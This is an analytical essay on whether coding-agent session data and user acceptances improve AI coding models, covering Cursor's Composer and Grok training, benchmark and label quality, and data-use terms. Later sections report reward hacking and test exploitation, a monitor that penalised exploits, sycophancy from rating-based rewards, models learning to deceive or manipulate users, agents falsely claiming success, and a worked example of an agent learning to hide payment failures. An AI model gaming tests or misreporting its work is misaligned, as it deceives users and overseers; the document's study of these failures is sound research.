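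Past sessions also helped Cursor choose a starting model. The company found sessions where earlier Composer models had to read a library's source code or search the web, and turned the facts they lacked into a quiz called FreshBench, which tests whether a model already knows them. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of the questions correctly, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 68.9%.

CursorBench's tasks come from real coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. In one, an engineer complains that a program reported failure after three attempts at an operation, even though the second and third succeeded. The agent has to use the source code and logs to trace the fault to a tool that converts new JavaScript into an older form. The median CursorBench request has 390 characters and needs 181 changed lines. In the public benchmarks that Cursor used for comparison, the median request has 1,185 to 3,055 characters,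 depending on the benchmark, and in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual it needs only 7 to 10 changed lines.

A benchmark influences which experiments a company keeps, although it doesn't update a model's weights. According to Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor uses CursorBench throughout training and evaluation. Session data therefore contributes to the model through CursorBench, though the benchmark needs few sessions. CursorBench is also a less independent measure of progress, because Cursor selected its methods partly by their results on it.

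### Composer 2.5: the same base and 25 times more synthetic tasks

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is a better comparison because Cursor built it on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) as Composer 2. Among other changes, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

Feature deletion is one way to produce such tasks. Suppose Cursor takes the online shop from the earlier example after the developer has finished it. An agent removes the discount-code feature and its supporting files but keeps the rest of the shop working. The tests for discount codes now fail, and the others still pass. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and earns a reward if the failing tests pass again. Nobody has to write a new test or judge the result. But if the developer never wrote a test to check that customers can't combine two codes, Composer won't learn that rule from the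 task either.

Another advantage of constructed tasks is that Cursor can choose how hard they are. When Composer began to solve most of its tasks during training, the team selected and created harder ones. If an agent attempts each task 16 times and succeeds 95% of the time, all 16 attempts will succeed on 44% of tasks, leaving no difference in correctness to learn from. At a 50% success rate, this almost never happens. A company that depends on live requests can't make its customers ask for harder work as the agent improves.

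Cursor's textual feedback addresses a different weakness of simulated RL by inserting hints where the agent went wrong. One attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single bad step hardly affects the final reward. Without a hint, the model might have a 30% chance of calling a tool that doesn't exist, while with a hint the chance might be 1%. Training then moves the probability without the hint towards the probability with it, for that turn only. The model still learns from the rest of the attempt through the ordinary reward.

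Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 73.7% for Composer 2, according to the news site gentic.news. If all 6.1 points came from using 25 times as many synthetic tasks, each doubling of the tasks added about 1.3 points. The true figure is uncertain because Cursor also changed the training methods and the difficulty of the tasks. Outsiders also cannot rule out a contribution from user data, because Composer 2.5's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data is undisclosed, according to the deeplearning.ai article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

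### Why the A/B gains look so much smaller

Cursor's A/B test of live training on Composer 1.5 found changes of only 2% to 3% in how often users kept edits or complained. Simulated training added 25 points to Kimi K2.5's CursorBench score, but benchmark scores and user behavior are different measures, so these results don't show that simulated training is ten times as effective as user feedback.

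A large gain on a benchmark of hard tasks can produce a much smaller gain in everyday use, where many requests are easy enough for either version of a model. Suppose Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 both succeed at the same four in five everyday requests, and the remaining fifth are as hard as the tasks in CursorBench. Composer 2's 17-point gain on CursorBench would then raise overall success from 88.8% to 92.3%, a relative gain of 3.8%, which is in the same range as the A/B results.

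The 25-point gain is also measured from a general model that Cursor had not yet adapted to its product. Live training began with a Composer model that simulation had already improved, so the easiest gains had probably been made. The gains can't be compared by the computing power they required either, because Cursor has not disclosed how much the live training used.

The published results show that simulated training can produce a large benchmark gain without live rewards. This supports the argument that it can substitute for live training on tasks that tests can check. The results don't include a direct comparison of the two methods. Cursor could make one by training the same checkpoint each way, spending the same amount on both, and running the two resulting models on CursorBench and in an A/B test.

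### Grok 4.5: trillions of tokens of Cursor data

Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, is the largest disclosed case of training on data from a coding agent. Cursor says in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering a wide range of interactions between users, codebases and software tools. If a long session contains 100,000 tokens, one trillion tokens would equal ten million such sessions, compared with almost 18,000 sessions in the public SWE-chat collection. But Cursor's data also includes existing software, and the company doesn't say what share is conversations and agent actions.

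The data seems to have served mainly as training text rather than as a source of reward. According to SpaceXAI's model card, Grok 4.5 had "supplemental training" on anonymised Cursor workflow data to improve its coding and its work as an agent. In the company's description of the next model, this stage comes after pretraining and before supervised fine-tuning and RL. Neither company says whether the model learned which edits users had accepted. If it did not, this training was closer to imitating sessions than to the Qwen team's preference learning, and it may have left much of the information in users' reactions unused.

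At launch, SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.5 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks but did not beat its competitors' largest and latest models, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5*. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives later and broader results. The table shows its coding benchmarks for which all four models have scores. The Grok models ran at "high" effort and the others ran at "max", which allows more reasoning, except on APEX-SWE, where GPT-5.6 Sol ran at "xhigh".

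| Benchmark | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE (integration and fault diagnosis) | 53.6% | 56.4% | 43.9% | 45.8% |
| FrontierCode (changes fit to merge) | 56.6% | 61.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| DeepSWE (long coding tasks) | 54.0% | 65.9% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 15.7% | 26.0% | 21.1% | 34.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (coding over many hours) | 29.4% | 31.9% | 48.8% | 42.5% |

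Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 on one of the five, and on SWE-Marathon it had the lowest score of the eight models listed. Its best relative result in the card was outside programming, on a benchmark of legal work. It scored 12.9% there, ahead of Anthropic's newer Opus 5 at 11.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2.5%. These results are weak evidence against the idea that trillions of tokens of coding data gave the model a large advantage specific to coding. Grok 4.5 might have done even worse without that data, and its rivals may have trained on session data of their own.

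### What else changed with Grok 4.5

Any improvement in Grok 4.5 over the previous Grok combines the effect of Cursor's data with that of a much larger model. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.5 and 4.6 as members of a family with about 1.5 trillion parameters. AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium* reports that in May Musk announced a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, three times as large as the one Grok's users then had. That model probably became Grok 4.5.

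Computing power also increased. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that training used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 processors. Comparing Grok 4.5 with Composer 2.5 doesn't help, because Composer 2.5 had a different base model and far fewer parameters.

The other training data also changed. Cursor mentions scientific tasks, research papers and other professional work, along with RL problems designed so that even leading models fail them. Engineers specified each problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the environment around it. Cursor describes this as one way its previous model sped up work on the next. This is also a feedback loop, but it uses the agents' work and needs no customer data.

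No one has published an ablation, an experiment that retrains a model with one ingredient removed. A developer could run one without training a second Grok 4.5, by training one copy of a small model on Cursor data and another on an equal amount of public code, then putting both through the same RL. Cursor's experiment with the small Qwen model was similar, but it varied the amount of continued pretraining instead of the data's source. SpaceXAI and Cursor may well have run such a test privately before committing trillions of tokens.

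Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, giving the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. A few months earlier, the Composer 2 report had argued that using engineers' private sessions avoided this kind of contamination. Product data and tests drawn from the same product are hard to keep separate, especially when its developers also use it every day.

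### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

Grok 4.6 followed in August. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated for the new model, describes Grok 4.6 as a further-trained version of the Grok 4.5 checkpoint, so its gains over Grok 4.5 can't be attributed to a larger model. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, compared with 56 for Grok 4.5. It also gained 11.9 points on DeepSWE.

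The model also had more training on anonymised Cursor workflow data, but SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) attributes the improvement more to a longer supplemental run with model-generated reasoning data, high-quality engineering data, and a better optimiser and training recipe. The company then had Grok 4.5 produce new trajectories for supervised fine-tuning and used models to filter out the bad ones. None of these steps requires a live user, unless the "engineering data" includes Cursor sessions, which the announcement doesn't make clear.

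On CursorBench 3.2 the improvement was smaller, from 66.7% to 69.9%. Neither figure is entirely reliable. Cursor said it had removed the leaked codebase from the data for future models, but Grok 4.6 started from weights already trained on that code, so the model may have inherited some of the advantage.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a new, larger base model and a longer RL run with more problems that take many hours. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, compared with 40.4% for Grok 4.6 and 51.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The announcement doesn't mention Cursor data. Training may still have included it, but outsiders can't separate its contribution to the six-point gain from those of the larger base model and longer RL run.

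### What the price of Cursor shows

SpaceX, which had already acquired xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion. According to tbreak, a technology news site, SpaceX signed a $10 billion partnership in April 2026 that included an option to buy Cursor, exercised the option on 16 June and completed the purchase on 14 August.

The $60 billion price is limited evidence about the data, because the companies agreed the option three months before Grok 4.5's release and could not have based the price on the model's public results. SpaceX may have known more by June, when it exercised the option. If Musk's announcement in May was about the future Grok 4.5, the main training run had finished about three weeks earlier, and SpaceX could have seen internal scores. The decision to exercise the option would then be slightly better evidence than the price, but still only evidence of what SpaceX expected.

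Besides logs, SpaceX also got Cursor's paying customers, research team and widely used product, and a place to sell future models. Cursor (2026) named access to SpaceX's computing power as its gain from the deal, and its announcement of the completed purchase did not mention training data. Even if SpaceX paid mostly for data, it might have wanted to keep that data from rivals, or to save itself years of building its own coding product. In Hagiu and Wright's model, data can help a company hold a market after the data has stopped improving the product much.

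### What other developers disclose

Cursor's announcement is unusually specific, and the formal documents for the same model give less detail. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the first version of its summary for the European Union, confirms that training used data from users but mentions only their interactions with Grok. The August update mentions Cursor workflow data but attributes it to the additional training for Grok 4.6. Both versions put the total text at more than ten trillion tokens, the highest category on the form, so even "trillions" of Cursor tokens can't be converted into a share of the total. xAI had disclosed even less in December 2025, when Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave it zero for disclosing which of its products supplied usage data for training.

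OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have described their training data sources in similarly broad terms. The August 2025 system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 lists information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists data from users who had opted in and data that the company generated internally. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists users' interactions with the model and data from the company's workforce among the sources.

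These descriptions are broad enough to cover coding-agent sessions, but the three cards don't report how many tokens came from such sessions, whether the developers used accepted and rejected edits as reward, or what happened when the developers left this data out. The same applies to employees' sessions. A developer's own engineers are an attractive source because the company can ask them what went wrong and check the code later. The Qwen team described this kind of data and published an experiment on it. "Internally generated" data in another company's card could be the same kind of data, or only synthetic tasks and answers written by models.

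The lack of disclosure makes it difficult to find a comparison group. Grok 4.5 had session data from Cursor, but its rivals may have had session data too, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their own coding agents. Their models' better results show that a company can build a leading coding model without Cursor's logs, though it may still need logs from another product.

### Did progress speed up when agent use grew?

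If session data had a very large effect, it might be visible in the whole industry's progress. People began to delegate far more programming to agents in 2025 and 2026, and Cursor alone has spoken of 10 to 100 times as much text for coding models to process. Over the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a roughly steady rate. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI, which maintains the index, found a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Its September 2026 update gives about 14 points a year since September 2024.

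The speed-up reported in Epoch's analysis began around April 2024, before coding agents were widely used, so their session data is unlikely to have caused it. No comparable speed-up followed when their use became widespread. This is evidence against a large recent acceleration from any cause, including a data flywheel.

Session data could still have contributed to the steady rise in the index. Suppose usable data grows tenfold every year, which is 3.3 doublings, and each doubling adds one point to the index. Session data then adds the same 3.3 points every year, so the line stays straight. The line would bend upwards only when that contribution began. If session data had been negligible before 2025, the yearly rise should have gone from about 14 points to 17 or 18, and a change that large would probably be visible by now. A contribution of one point a year would be too small to notice.

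Another input could also have slowed while session data became more useful, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged. Without the new data, progress might have fallen to 10 points a year. The index also combines many benchmarks, which would dilute a strong effect confined to programming. It tracks the best model from any company, which may not be the model that learns most from its users. Training a model on logs and releasing it also takes time, so sessions from the summer of 2026 may have had little influence on the scores so far.

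## What acceptances, edits and passing tests measure, and what training on them does

Session data can do little to improve a model if the records measure the quality of work poorly. An acceptance shows that somebody allowed a change, and a passing test shows that the program met the conditions tested. A developer who trains a model on either assumes the code is also correct.

### Merge rates and what they leave out

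*AIDev* (2026) describes the dataset used in much of the research on this question, which consists of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. It contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents up to August 2025, 87% of them from OpenAI's Codex. When a maintainer merges a pull request, the change becomes part of the project, so a merge is the public counterpart of an accepted diff.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests, from repositories with more than 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). Maintainers merged 71.5% of them. The merge rate was 82.6% for Codex, 65.2% for Cursor, 59.0% for Claude Code, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for Copilot.

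These figures are weak evidence of which agent writes the best code. Developers who use Codex usually review its work before they open a pull request, so they can discard bad work before it is counted. The figures also depend on which pull requests a study includes. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used the same dataset but kept only closed pull requests that were in repositories with permissive licences and had a comment from someone other than the creator. Copilot's rate in this sample was 68.0%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) ranks Claude first instead of Codex. A company that trains on acceptances also has to decide how to count work that nobody has judged yet.

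A merge also partly reflects who submitted the work. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) fitted statistical models to 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of whether a pull request was merged, for both human and agent work. If maintainers trust some people more than others, a model trained on merges learns from that trust as well as from the code.

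### Twice the output with less human review

The best evidence from inside a company comes from a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper calls the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

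Review changed much more. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Silent approvals stayed at about half.

These percentages understate the change because the company's total volume also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number without any human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. A company that trained on these merges would have about three times as many labels, but only 1.7 times as many with a reviewer's comments. Some silent approvals surely followed a careful reading, but we can't tell from the log which ones did.

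The stable revert rate is some reassurance. Soon after merging AI-written work, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss unnoticed defects and code that is merely hard to maintain.

The same data don't establish whether better models attract more delegation, which a data flywheel depends on. Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while three new Claude models came out. But when He and colleagues tested a made-up release date of August 2025, it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did. Use was growing so steadily that they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience with the tools. They also can't attribute the whole doubling to AI. Their main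 estimate is that adopting AI and continuing to use it raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46.

### Recorded sessions and the code that lasts

The SWE-chat sessions show what people did with an agent's code before a merge. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 55.9% when person and agent wrote it together. Baumann and colleagues also ran a security scanner on each commit. It flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, 0.15 in the shared ones and 0.12 where people wrote all the code themselves. The kinds of project may differ, and scanners raise false alarms, so the agent's autonomy may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a reward for kept lines would favour the sessions written mostly by the agent, which had about three times as many security warnings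 per thousand lines as the shared ones.

Failed sessions may also be missing from the data. A judging model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If people had abandoned a fifth of all sessions before the tool recorded them, and each deserved a zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

Survival studies track whether merged code is later changed or deleted. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. By then, later commits had changed or deleted 24.1% of the lines from supervised agents such as Copilot and Codex, 34.5% of human lines and 38.0% of Devin's, with every pull request counted equally. Within the same repository, lines from supervised agents were about a quarter less likely than human lines to be modified at any given time, while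 Devin's did not clearly differ from human lines.

When code survival is used as a label, the reasons for changes matter more than the totals. Judging by commit messages, about 36% of the commits that modified agent code fixed bugs, compared with 33% for human code. Most of the rest added features or adapted the code to new environments. These shares are uncertain because they come from keyword rules, which Rahman and colleagues later found agree poorly with human readers.

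Agent code can also last as long as human code and still need more repair. Rahman and colleagues describe a study of 182 repositories in which Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how soon code changed, but a 49% higher rate of corrective changes to agent code. They add that this result depends on how the reasons for changes are classified. They also describe a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, in which the odds of needing a verified fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans'. A company that measured only whether code survived would miss such differences.

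### Four sources of error in acceptance labels

People accept some work without reading it. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical open-source project merges almost nothing without review. Among projects that do merge unreviewed work, 69% of agents' pull requests for tests were merged unreviewed, as were 41% of those that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. The rates for human work ranged from 8% to 14%. Unread tests are a problem because a company may later use them to judge other work.

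A few heavy users may supply many of the unread acceptances. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects, where human colleagues reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. A company that counts every acceptance equally therefore gives the most weight to the heaviest users' habits.

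Other users reject work that is correct. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which researchers read rejected agent pull requests and found three main causes: reviewers had abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they failed a build or test. Only a failed build or test is good evidence of a fault. In the checkout example, the developer might discard a working discount feature because the sales team has cancelled the promotion. Preference learning would then make the model less likely to write that code, although nothing was wrong with it. The same problem arises when developers reject correct code as a matter of taste.

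Some faults appear only after training has used the label. Rahman and colleagues found that later commits had modified 8.3% of supervised agents' lines within 14 days of the merge and 24.1% by the end of the study. A company that waited two weeks before labelling the work would miss about two-thirds of those modifications, and Cursor's five-hour cycle would miss almost all of them. Most modifications aren't repairs, but the company needs to know about the ones that are. Waiting longer gives better labels, but by then the company may have replaced the model many times.

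People tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to handle, so acceptance rates partly reflect which tasks they choose. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports merge rates of 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. At those rates, a team whose requests are half documentation and half performance work would accept 69.5% of the agent's work. If documentation grew to nine-tenths of requests, the acceptance rate would rise to 81.1% with no change in the model.

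Selection also affects which skills the model is trained on. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Records from such a company would contain relatively little of the old, tangled code that agents most need to get better at handling. A developer can partly correct for easy tasks by subtracting the usual acceptance rate for each kind of task from the reward. An accepted documentation change would then receive 0.16 and an accepted performance improvement 0.45. This correction can't supply examples of tasks that nobody delegated.

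### When 10% of acceptances are wrong

As an invented example, suppose users accept 800 of 1,000 changes and reject the other 200. Of the accepted changes, 80 (10%) are wrong, and 50 of the rejected ones are correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 720 | 50 | 770 |
| Wrong | 80 | 150 | 230 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The agent was wrong 23% of the time, and users caught 150 of its 230 errors. Training only on accepted work therefore cuts the share of wrong examples from 23% to 10%. In the simplified model from Feng and colleagues, most of the accepted examples would be correct as long as the agent was wrong less than 73% of the time. If the next agent is wrong as often as its training data, 10% of the time, and users judge it just as carefully, about 4% of the work they accept in the next round will be wrong. If the errors are scattered, repeating this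 process can gradually remove them.

The same totals in the table can lead to a much worse result if the 80 errors have one cause. Say 180 of the changes involve something that can fail, such as a card payment. The agent correctly reports the failure in 90 of them and hides it in the other 90. Users accept 80 of the changes that hide the failure, because the page looks clean, but only 63 of those that report it, because an error message looks like a fault.

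If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each behaviour by its acceptance rate, the agent hides failures in 56% of such cases after one round, 77% after five and 92% after ten. Over the first five rounds, the acceptance rate for these changes rises from 79.4% to 84.5%, so the agent would seem to the company to be steadily improving while it was getting worse.

A spot check of accepted work could measure the 10%, but reviewers would have to sort the errors by cause to tell these two cases apart. A correction from a user who discovers a hidden failure would help if it came soon enough. A test that simulates a declined payment and checks for an error message would expose the problem within seconds.

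### Passing tests can also be wrong labels

Test results can also be wrong, and researchers published a detailed audit of such errors in November 2026. SWE-Gym is a public collection of 2,438 training tasks made from GitHub issues. The agent sees the issue, and its reward depends on whether its code passes hidden tests taken from the original repair. These tests are usually checked by confirming that they fail on the old code and pass on the original repair. Tests that meet this standard may still reject a different, equally good repair.

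Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had two AI models compare each check in the tests with the issue. Where either model suspected that a check was unfair, agents wrote an alternative repair that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. They counted a task as flawed only if the tests rejected a repair that at least one model considered reasonable after any cross-review. By this standard, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks they judged (55%) had a test that rejected correct work.

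The auditing models may have been somewhat too strict. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 checks the models had flagged, without knowing the models' verdicts. In 33 cases, both found that neither the issue nor the repository specified what the test required. They rarely said this of checks the models had cleared.

About half of the flawed tests required behaviour that wasn't requested in the issue. Others depended on unspecified interfaces, exact wording or arbitrary design choices. In one task, the issue specified an error for trying to remove a permission that doesn't exist, but the test also required a particular error message. The model that Zhang and colleagues later trained failed all eight attempts, but succeeded in seven of eight after they added one sentence giving the message.

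The tests also passed many wrong solutions. Of 1,854 different solutions that passed, at least 26.1% were wrong and another 37.3% remained undecided. Zhang and colleagues counted a solution as wrong only if a short program exposed a fault that the original repair didn't have.

To see how much the errors matter, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on sets of 512 tasks, three times on each set. The original and audited sets were nearly equally difficult. The table gives average scores on tasks outside the training data.

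| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, minus those the starting model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong solutions | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other, compared with training on the original tasks. Averaged over both benchmarks, the model gained 3.9 points over its starting score with the audited tasks and 1.4 with the original ones. This is good evidence that correct labels matter, but it comes from one small model, and the scores of individual training runs overlap on each benchmark. The audit also replaced many tasks, so better labels may not explain the whole difference.

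An easier remedy, dropping every task that the model never solves, didn't work as well. Of the original tasks that the model never solved, 74% were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. But under GRPO, the training method, the model learns almost nothing from a task on which all eight attempts fail, so an impossible task mostly wastes computing time. The harmful tasks are those with a flawed test that a few attempts happen to pass. They accounted for a fifth of the groups of attempts from which the model learned.

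In one of these groups, all eight attempts added a warning that the issue had asked for. The two that passed used the original programmer's exact sentence, and four others failed only because they worded it differently. Training therefore favoured that wording over other correct repairs, just as training on acceptance data can favour a developer's personal taste.

The extra tests in the last row caught about a quarter of the wrong solutions that had previously passed, but they made no detectable difference to the scores. This doesn't prove that wrong solutions are harmless, because the benchmarks' own tests can also pass wrong code and so can't show whether the model produces less of it.

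The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in AI model fees, so a company can correct many labels without any users. But session records could still help, as one repaired task shows. The sentence that raised it from zero successes to seven is the kind a developer would type after seeing the wrong message. An issue copied from GitHub often lacks such a sentence, whereas a session log may contain both the first attempt and the missing requirement.

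### When a model learns to exploit the tests

Zhang and colleagues studied tests that misjudge honest attempts. A model in training can also find ways to pass without solving the problem, for example by finding an existing answer or interfering with the evaluation. *The Verification Horizon* reports that one kind of shortcut appeared in only 4.3% of attempts during training. Those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so training can make even a rare shortcut more common.

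The Qwen team had already removed known leaks from the training environments. It then added a monitor that examined everything the agent did during a task and reduced the reward for suspicious actions. An AI reviewer periodically looked through recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. On average over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed by using an exploit fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

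The ordinary pass rate was misleading because it combined passes with and without a detected exploit. The unmonitored model passed 68.8% of the time and the monitored one 61.1%, so a company that looked only at passing tests would have chosen the model that exploited them. But the monitored model solved about 50% more tasks without a detected exploit.

The size of the improvement depends on the monitor, because the same monitor was used in training and to classify solutions as clean. Any exploit it missed would be counted as a clean solution. A stronger check would be to have people who had no part in the training inspect a sample of the "clean" solutions.

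METR compared tests with human judgement more directly in an experiment it reported in March 2026. Maintainers of open-source projects reviewed agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. They would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. Some of the rejected solutions could probably have been fixed after another round of review. Such a round would also record the maintainer's knowledge, which a benchmark that only runs tests does not collect.

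### What optimising for approval does

The clearest example of what happens when developers reward approval itself comes from chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

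OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, including A/B tests in which users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings, but it shows that an A/B test can miss the damage when it measures the same kind of immediate approval that the model was trained to earn. Cursor's test of Composer 1.5 would have a similar weakness if its measures were also part of the reward.

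For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a reservation had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Safety training and filtering with judge models helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

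These users were simulated, and the researchers had made some of them easy to manipulate. Later work suggests that real people also reward flattery. In 2025 experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people rated flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, even though those answers made them less willing to repair a conflict with someone else.

As with the false booking, a coding agent can say that it has finished a task when it hasn't. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Nobody has shown that training on approval caused this. A coding agent's log usually contains evidence against a false claim of success, whereas there is no such record when a chatbot tells someone that a business idea is brilliant. If an agent reports that all tests pass while the last run shows three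 failures, a simple program can detect the contradiction.

Adding the test result to the reward doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pleased user and 0 for a disappointed one, and a failed test subtracts 0.5. An agent that fails and admits it scores −0.5, while one that fails and claims success scores 0.5 if the user believes it. The test lowers both scores by the same amount, so lying still scores 1 point higher. To remove the incentive, the developer has to penalize the false claim itself by enough to outweigh the user's approval. If half of false claims are detected, that penalty must exceed 2.

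Running the program also helps when the goal is partly a matter of taste. The Qwen team trained models to build web pages with several kinds of AI judge. When the judges looked only at code and screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the working page gave better results, and code length stayed stable. Using this judge's verdicts to select training examples raised an intermediate model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

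Training on approval can cause harm that doesn't make a program fail. A page with a security hole can work as expected, pass its tests and please its owner for months. Individual users also see too few sessions to notice a pattern, which is why Composer could avoid risky edits by asking reasonable questions. The people most like the 2% in the simulated experiment are those who never read the code. A model that could recognise them from their messages might learn to be less careful with their work, and training on their acceptances would reinforce this. Researchers haven't demonstrated this in a coding agent, but a company could test for it by giving its agent the same tasks, worded as an expert and as a novice would word them, and comparing the code.

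## Company terms and disputes: how much agent work may be used for training

A company that stores an accurate record of how good an agent's work was may still have no right to train on that record. This right mostly depends on a default setting in the product, which companies usually set differently for individuals and businesses.

### Default settings

Cursor's *Terms of Service* rule out training on what users type and what the agent suggests unless the user has explicitly agreed. Users control this with a setting called Privacy Mode. When it is off, the company may store and train on codebases, prompts, code snippets and "editor actions", according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Editor actions presumably include accepting or rewriting a diff. Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from the UK government's environment department, explains that people on the Free and Pro plans have to choose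 a setting themselves. For teams, Privacy Mode is on by default, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, and an administrator can stop members from turning it off.

GitHub, by contrast, allows training on individual users' Copilot data unless they opt out. This policy applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans from 24 April 2026. Until then, GitHub had ruled out training on data from any plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+*. People who had already opted out of GitHub's earlier data collection remain opted out, and the policy doesn't cover the Business and Enterprise plans.

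| Product and plan | Training by default | How to change it | Storage limit for training data | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Free and Pro | The user chooses | Privacy Mode setting | None given | 3 September 2026 |
| Cursor for teams | No | Privacy Mode setting, which an administrator can lock | No training data while Privacy Mode is on | 3 September 2026 |
| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes | Opt-out in the privacy settings | None given | 24 April 2026 |
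| Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | No action needed | No training data | 24 April 2026 |

The Cursor dates come from archived copies. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, has a copy of the data-use page, and its *AI Model Training Opt-In* quotes the training clause.

Other companies' defaults vary as much. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 and now trains on chat transcripts and coding sessions unless users opt out, according to a summary alongside Feedbagel's *GitHub Updates Copilot Data Usage Policy*. Anthropic had previously described using data from users who opted in. JetBrains' *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice* allows the programming-tool maker to collect detailed code-related data by default from individuals with non-commercial licences. Zed, which makes a code editor, trains on customers' data only if they explicitly opt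 in.

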